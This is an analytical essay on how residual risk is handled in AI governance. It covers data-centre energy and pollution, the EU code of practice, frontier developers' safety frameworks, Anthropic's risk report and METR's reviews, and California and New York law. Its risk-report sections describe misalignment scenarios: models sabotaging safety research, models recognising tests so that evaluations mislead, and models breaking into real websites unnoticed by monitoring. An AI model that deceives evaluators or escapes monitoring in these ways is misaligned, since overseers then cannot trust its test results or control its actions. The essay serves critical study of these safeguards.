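In August 2025 Google published one of the most detailed estimates of the energy a chatbot uses to reply. It estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about a minute and a half. This includes cooling and idle computers kept ready in case demand rises. Google also estimated that the median prompt emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

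OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. If a chatbot with that many prompts used as much energy for each one as Gemini's median, it would need

0.24 Wh × 2,500,000,000 = 600,000,000 Wh, or 600 megawatt-hours a day

| | Per prompt | Per year at 2.5 billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 219 GWh |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 27,000 tonnes |
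| Water | 0.26 ml | 237,000 cubic metres |

This is a constant demand of 25 megawatts, or 2.5% of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses at full power. It is about 0.005% of American electricity consumption, which is roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. Yet researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Much of the 2023 total went to ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming films. The rest included uses of AI that a count of chatbot prompts would leave out, such as ranking search results and choosing advertisements.

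The estimate for prompts is also too low, because a total depends on the mean and Google published a median. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a question with a very long document attached could take about 40 watt-hours. If one prompt in a hundred were like that and the rest took 0.24, the mean would be

99% × 0.24 + 1% × 40 = 0.64 Wh

The median would barely change, but total consumption would be 2.7 times as high. AI agents that work on a task for hours make this problem worse.

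Google's electricity figure leaves out training the model and manufacturing the chips. Its water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. Mistral, a French AI company, published an estimate of 45 millilitres of water for a one-page reply, more than 170 times Google's figure. The two companies' models and replies differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Mistral counting water used further up the supply chain. Le Goff welcomes both analyses as evidence that public pressure can make companies more open. Until companies count the same things, a company could meet a limit on water per prompt by changing its accounting instead of using less water.

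Emissions raise a similar difficulty, because Google subtracts the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if a particular data centre runs on power from a gas plant. At the average emissions of the US grid, about 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same 219 GWh would produce about 81,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, three times the figure in the table. Ignoring the contracts completely would be unfair too, since they can pay for new wind farms, but clean electricity bought elsewhere does not clean the air around a data centre. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists warns that companies' true carbon footprint may be up to 662% higher than they report, and proposes that Congress have NIST and the Department of Energy develop uniform measures.

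### Gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility could not initially provide enough power, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. In November the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that supplies the region's electricity, gave xAI the approval it needed to draw 150 megawatts from the grid.

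The turbines were more contentious. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can aggravate asthma. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already close to heavy industry. The county health department, which enforces air-quality law in Memphis, said the turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, disagreed. In spring 2025 it photographed 35 turbines from the air, and it estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced it intended to sue.

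In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027. The permit required pollution controls and allowed the company to emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year. Under federal law, a site that can emit 10 tons of formaldehyde a year is a "major source" and faces stricter rules, so the permit kept xAI just below that threshold.

A public authority set those limits on pollution in tons per year, after residents had a chance to object, and the permission had an end date. The AI frameworks leave open who decides how much harm may remain, and for how long. xAI's risk management framework for its models covers dangers such as malicious use and loss of control, but not air pollution in Memphis.

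The case also shows weaknesses in relying on environmental law. The turbines ran for about a year before the permit, so nearby residents breathed the pollution before anyone set a limit. xAI later set up more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator also let temporary ones run without a permit. A permit for one site also doesn't control the combined effect of many sites. Le Goff finds the same fault in Europe, where environmental assessments examine each new data centre separately and don't address the continuing impact of existing ones.

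Grid regulators are better placed than AI developers to deal with the total electricity demand of data centres, because a developer can't work out that total from the energy use of its own model. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2025, the country's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must eventually get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources in Ireland.

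### Who should set the limit?

The best argument for leaving environmental limits to energy and environmental law is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from training a model or smelting aluminium. A limit that applied only to AI would leave equally polluting uses of electricity unrestricted. General rules can also limit the total emissions from many sources. The EU caps the combined emissions of its power stations and large factories, which must surrender tradable allowances to cover what they emit. If a data centre causes a gas plant to run for longer, the plant has to surrender more allowances, which leaves fewer for everyone else. The AI developer doesn't have to work out whether its own share of emissions is acceptable.

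Supporters of environmental criteria in AI frameworks can reply that many places have no such cap, and that an energy regulator sees only how much electricity a site uses. The regulator can't tell whether a company is using its largest model for questions a much smaller one could handle, but the developer can, and it chooses which model to use long before anyone applies for a permit. Gailhofer and colleagues judged Parliament's proposals for recording and reducing energy use feasible and proportionate.

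They also found that most of these requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which was a serious flaw. The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on the harm they could do to people. A small program that grades exams would have had to log its electricity use, while a popular video generator that used thousands of times as much might not. Parliament's separate rules for foundation models would have closed part of this gap. Even so, each provider would have judged its own residual risk, and nearly all could truthfully have called their share of global emissions negligible.

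Limits on total energy use, water use and pollution belong in energy and environmental law, where a regulator can add up the contributions and refuse a permit. AI frameworks are better suited to rules on measurement and design. They could require developers to publish the energy used in training and operation, measured by a common method, and to explain why a task needs the model they chose. Indirect harms, such as excess fertiliser use, should go through the ordinary risk process, because they come from the system's decisions and the provider can reduce them by changing the software.

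Customers can apply some pressure without waiting for either kind of law. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, worked with a coalition of public agencies to write a handbook on adding environmental criteria to government purchases of AI. A city buying a chatbot for its website can ask each bidder how much energy its product uses per thousand replies and consider the answer in its decision. The city can also reject a supplier that refuses to provide the figure, though it can't set a limit for the whole industry.

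## Frontier models: catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards

The AI catastrophes that people fear most, such as an epidemic that a small group starts with a model's help, have never happened, so nobody can count them the way Waymo counts its crashes or engineers meter a data centre's electricity. The formula for driverless fleets, which divides 3 by the time without an event to get an upper bound on the rate, is little help. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and four years without an AI catastrophe give an upper bound of three catastrophes every four years.

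Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have to decide whether to release each new one. They have no accident record to rely on, so they use tests of what a model can do and arguments about whether their safeguards will hold.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a scale that affects the public or society as a whole. This duty is separate from Article 9, which doesn't cover general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

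*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet that duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A developer that signs the code has to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model.

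For each risk, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. To comply, the developer can give the estimate in words, as a score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines an unlikely event with a high impact, or in numbers, as a matrix with percentages and sums of money.

The developer then divides each of the four risks into tiers. It must be able to measure the tiers, define them at least partly by what a model can do, and include at least one that its model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that can correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes, and the next might cover models that can replace a scarce specialist. The developer decides how much risk it will accept at each tier and explains why that keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. As under the NIST framework, nobody sets a maximum for how much risk the developer can accept.

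A developer does have to leave a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit. Suppose its next tier starts at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its new model scores 48%. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, since the model may improve after the test when the developer gives it new tools, which might add five points. The margin also has to allow for errors in the assessment, since the testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance, which might add four more. The total would be 57%, just below the threshold for the next tier.

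The margin must also cover uncertainty about how well the safeguards work. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 95% in use, five times as many get through. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how large these allowances should be, so a developer under pressure could choose ones small enough for its model to pass.

A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The rule applies to development as well as release, which matters because an unreleased model can still be stolen.

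A developer that accepts the remaining risk must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts the model on the market and reassess its approach at least every 12 months, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. In the report, the developer has to justify its decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The requirement to describe those conditions is one of the best ideas in the code because it gives a regulator something specific to watch, as do the measurements that UL 4600 calls for in a driverless car's safety case.

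Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines on the same scale as for high-risk systems. As with Article 9, officials can overrule a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they have no agreed figure to compare it with.

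### What three developers have written down

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

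| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The benefits of its models exceed their costs to the world | Models do not cause severe harm | The risk of severe harm is at an acceptable level |
| Abilities that trigger safeguards | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system, automated research | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
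| Test for the safeguards | A "strong argument" against a significant increase in catastrophic harm | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | An adequate safety case |
| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 200 people might meet neither definition.

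OpenAI has two thresholds for each ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. At the Critical level, where a model could open new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also be in place during development. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

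None of the three tests for safeguards is precise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, states that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Unlike ALARP's "gross disproportion", "sufficiently minimized" has no case law, and the company that wrote the phrase also interprets it.

The people who sign off on residual risk all work for the developer or answer to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it assesses the residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

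### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy contained a firmer commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the 2023 policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without that promise.

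The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The "strong argument" standard in the table belongs to this second set. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for its current weapons and sabotage thresholds but doesn't guarantee it.

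Anthropic reasons that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

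Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

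The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and a pause by one company could do little good. But competition was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. The new conditions will seldom apply in a close race, because no company will have clear evidence that it is far ahead.

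Anthropic has also signed the EU code, under which it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is a kind of promise to pause, but much looser than its 2023 promise because Anthropic writes the acceptance criteria.

In exchange for the lost commitment, the public gets a report from Anthropic every three to six months on the risk left after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), the same blogger admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because the company disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept quiet.

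### A risk report from claim to conclusion

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which it uses internally and has no plans to release. One section covers how likely a misaligned model is to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. A misaligned model acts on aims or habits that its developers would reject.

Anthropic splits this risk by kind of misalignment, and breaks each part down as follows:

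risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is much like the hospital's calculation for missed bleeds, except that Anthropic fills in the terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim | Will safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
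| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Separate claims cover misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, the range of dangers considered, and whether models could do harm without leaving visible signs.

Four kinds of evidence support the estimate of "very unlikely". Anthropic's experience with earlier models suggests that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how it trained the current models each suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Direct tests of the current models' behaviour suggest that it is unlikely.

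Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The hospital's software and second reader, for example, could both miss a bleed because it is faint. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones could be misleading.

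The words also leave room for very different amounts of risk. Take the second row, and suppose that "very unlikely" means 1%, that such misalignment would lead to a catastrophe one time in ten in a given year, and that "somewhat likely" means safeguards would prevent 60% of those catastrophes:

1% × 10% × 40% = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 a year

If "very unlikely" means 0.01%, the answer is 1 in 250,000. These figures are invented, but both are fair readings of the words. Britain's draft upper limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more is 1 in 100,000 a year. The 1 in 250,000 result is below this limit, but the other reading gives 1 in 2,500, which is 40 times the limit.

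According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims add up to a "very low" risk, but the company raised its rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Anthropic later attributed the change to recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Allowing for uncertainty in this way resembles the EU code's safety margin, applied to the final rating. The higher rating also continues a trend, since Anthropic's April update on one model had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

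The same blogger accepts many of the claims but disputes the second row's "somewhat likely". If severe misalignment were widespread and Anthropic hadn't noticed it, the company probably wouldn't have taken effective action against it. Anthropic does monitor its models, but the models broke into real websites during the cybersecurity tests, and the company found out only when it searched old records. The blogger also doubts that ruling out the report's eight routes to catastrophe rules out the rest, since Anthropic had prepared for those eight.

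One safeguard described in the report covered fewer conversations than assumed. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. During those eleven months, any estimate of residual risk that assumed the filters covered everyone was too low.

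### METR's reviews

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, has checked some of these judgements by reviewing several of Anthropic's reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relies only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But the company had the right to veto publication, and no regulated manufacturer can block a bad review in this way.

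In November METR published a review of another section, on the risk from models that automate AI research, this time with access to extensive private data. AI that speeds up its own development could make every other danger arrive sooner, before anyone has prepared. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this risk, which is met if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

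Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, models' effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year brings two years' growth:

9² = 81 times

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version, which said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the same baseline, that would be

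9^1.97 ≈ 76 times

A model that needs new precautions at 81 very likely needs them at 76 too. Brinsa reports that METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had been more critical in the spring, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

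Readers have to take much of this on trust. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That motive is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk it describes, but the public can't check the reviewers' conclusion without it.

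On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". It didn't say which models or how much acceleration it expected. Four days earlier, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, had interpreted the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

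Anthropic was right to allow for expectations, because faster progress can be measured only after it has happened. The policy's response is less impressive. It calls for much closer logging of AI development, ambitious security research and more thorough tests of the models. An outside reviewer must now assess any report whose redactions would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop at the threshold if it lacked the required safeguards, but the current one lets it continue if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve.

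### Capability thresholds in place of measured risk

METR could call the risk low and still think Anthropic had crossed its capability threshold because the threshold concerns only what a model can do. The risk also depends on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards.

Suppose one person in ten million would use a capable model to attempt mass murder. If the model is open to 900 million people, about 90 would try. If it is open only to 9,000 scientists, the expected number is 0.0009, even before any vetting. The model has the same abilities and crosses the same threshold in both settings, but the expected number of attackers differs by a factor of 100,000.

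A threshold can also be too lenient. A framework may require no extra safeguards for a model just below the threshold, even though giving a little help to millions of people could be more dangerous than giving a lot of help to a few.

Developers still have good reasons to use capability thresholds. They can test a model's abilities before release, but they can't test how many terrorists will use it. An estimate of likelihood would rest mostly on guesses about the intentions of people who might misuse the model. A company that wanted to launch could adjust those guesses until the risk looked small, which is harder to do with a threshold set in advance.

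The frameworks also consider likelihood at a later stage. OpenAI's safeguards must address the chance of severe harm in the setting where it deploys the model. Google DeepMind states some of its thresholds in terms of additional expected harm. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, so a change in use can move a model past the threshold. This answers much of the objection if the developer carries out the later stage as carefully as the tests.

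A more troubling problem is that models' abilities have become hard to measure. Axios reported that Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic (2026) had already written in February that confidently ruling out an earlier research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. A threshold loses much of its advantage over an estimate of risk when the test result is also a judgement.

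Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. In July it clarified that rapid progress due to AI wouldn't count if other factors slowed the overall pace. It published plausible reasons for the change, and four months later it said it had met the revised threshold anyway. But even good reasons don't justify changing a threshold after seeing how a model measures against it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects companies to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and argues that they should keep to the original even at some real disadvantage to themselves.

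### Marginal risk, and why the total can rise

The other substitute is a marginal risk analysis, in which, as Anthropic defines it, a developer argues that the risks from its own systems are relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise. Google DeepMind said in an earlier version of its framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did.

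There is a sound argument for this. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous advice, another company that refuses to give the same advice inconveniences its honest customers without protecting anyone. A strict limit on one developer could increase the risk if its customers moved to a less careful rival.

The trouble comes when each developer takes the last one's model as its baseline. Suppose that the first model creates one unit of risk a year and that each later release adds 10% to the existing total. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. After 20 releases, the total is

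1.1^20 = 6.7 units

Under this method, risk can reach nearly seven times its original level without anyone ever having to decide to accept that much. GAMAB, the European transport rule, is less prone to this problem because it compares a new railway's safety with an established standard, and the state of the art in railways doesn't change every few months.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably." Each developer may be right that it can't stop the others. But if five companies all treat the risk from the other four as unavoidable, they will present a risk that they jointly create, and could jointly avoid, as outside anyone's control.

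A fixed baseline would stop the total risk from rising unnoticed. OpenAI uses one in its High threshold for biological weapons, which compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. However, neither company has to use the fixed date when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU code also allows comparisons, and METR's (2025) template based on the code has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". The reference model must meet conditions to count as safe, which makes this better than a comparison with whatever a rival has released.

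Anthropic has set some conditions on its own use of the method. If it believes the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

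These checks make the decision more honest, but they don't limit the total risk. OpenAI's proviso would limit it if anyone could measure the overall risk well enough to apply the proviso. No developer oversees the whole industry the way aviation regulators oversee a whole aircraft. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its policy, where it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

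### California and New York

American states have begun to regulate these developers without setting a limit. GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both built on voluntary frameworks.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. This threshold is far lower than those in the companies' own definitions, and Anthropic addresses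 it in separate compliance documents.

A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both before deployment. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

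SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. This is an improvement, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can be penalized for breaking a strict limit but may never clearly break a vague one. The law doesn't set a maximum level of catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator,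 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The original bill might have required a court to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is reasonable, even though no such catastrophe has ever happened. The amended act lets a developer decide this itself, provided it publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents.

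## Is the language too abstract to act on?

New York's original bill depended on the word "unreasonable". Similar words, such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", appear in nearly every AI risk framework. Critics complain that nobody can act on these words, but they are treating three different faults as one.

Suppose the hospital's policy is to keep harm from missed bleeds "at an acceptable level". Two managers could read "acceptable" differently, so the hospital defines it as harm within the board's limit. Everyone now understands the word, but nobody can apply the policy until the board sets a limit, which it does at five serious injuries a year. When the count reaches seven, nobody has written down what should happen next, and the software keeps running while the managers arrange a meeting.

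A framework can leave its terms undefined, set no limit on acceptable risk, or specify no action for a risk that exceeds the limit. Better definitions would fix only the first of these problems.

### What twelve developers have promised

The most detailed evidence concerns frontier developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, and 100% if it met the highest standard.

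Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause. A company that copied its rivals' best answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by using what others have already written. Three of the criteria closely match the three faults.

| Fault | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
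|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | Measurable thresholds for dangerous abilities | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| No limit | A stated tolerance for risk | The highest score was 22% |
| No stated action | A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | The highest score was 50%, and 8 of 12 scored 25% or less |

Most companies define their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and don't explain what counts as meaningful. Google DeepMind removed a number from its framework. The second version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, but the third refers only to "historical rates".

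No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept. xAI leaves itself plenty of room by saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". The companies did better at describing how they make decisions, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their protocols on whether to develop or deploy a model.

The scores call for some caution. The researchers gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. They deliberately marked down phrases such as "we may consider", so the low scores can't be used to prove that discretion does harm. Two reviewers checked every score, but they started from scores that colleagues had already given. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.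 Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas here they scored 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus on written commitments.

The quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are published, and anyone can check the main finding by looking for a limit in the frameworks.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar view in their literature review. They separate problems that come from scientific disagreement from those that come from poor practice or a poor fit with established risk management. They don't blame scientific disagreement for the shortage of acceptance criteria tied to harm, or for developers' uneven use of the criteria they have. Objectives, by contrast, are hard to define because a model that can do many jobs gives its developer many goals, which may conflict and change as the model improves.

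Developers' frameworks handle overall residual risk less well. They often don't explain how to combine different risks, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. Under an older principle, "globally at least equivalent", a developer could accept one risk if it had reduced other risks by at least as much. The developer could then offset extra help for hackers against better protection from fraud, even though different people would be harmed. This review isn't fully independent support for the scoring study, because Henry Papadatos is an author of both and both draw on the same proposal for managing frontier risk.

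### Evidence from people who use frameworks

Researchers know much less about how hospitals, banks and employers cope with the wording. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested the NIST framework on simulated staff at a lender. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles, from system owner to senior executive, and faced three difficult cases, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. Each case involved either an ordinary model for assessing loans or an AI assistant for the staff who assess them. With five runs of each combination, there were

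4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 responses

which a language model then scored.

The simulated staff had little trouble turning NIST's wording into tasks for their own jobs. They found it harder to get a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, and to get the decision back to the people who had to carry it out. The framework also suited the ordinary model better than the assistant, whose risks depended on how heavily staff relied on it.

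If real staff behave like this, a clear route from a warning to a decision would help more than better definitions. But a language model can produce fluent NIST-style prose on demand, so its success with the wording is weak evidence that a busy middle manager would also succeed. The researchers say they weren't trying to predict how real people would behave.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of one large company use an online tool to work out which tier of the EU AI Act their AI systems belonged in. The researchers watched 11 of them and left the other 67 to work alone. Terms such as "safety component" caused confusion, partly because EU machinery law defines that term differently. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about other EU product laws. Participants opened definitions and examples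 more often than other kinds of help.

This is decent evidence that definitions and examples help people with unclear words. But the employees were answering a question that has a right answer, at least in principle. Even with a perfect definition of "acceptable", the brain-scan company would still have to decide whether four injuries are too many.

Interviews in the neighbouring field of privacy suggest what can go wrong later. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), professionals described assessments that focused on risks to the organisation instead of risks to the people whose data it held. Some called risk assessment subjective, and some said follow-up was often lacking, so the organisation might never put the agreed safeguards in place. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, similarly called companies' use of practices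 like NIST's "sporadic and selective at best". Clearer wording might make such neglect easier to see, but it wouldn't make organisations follow through.

### Counting the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure how much the general wording leaves out. Five researchers went line by line through the NIST framework, a British data protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. Four industry experts reviewed the results. The researchers found 136 concerns in all, and reported that the NIST framework left 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

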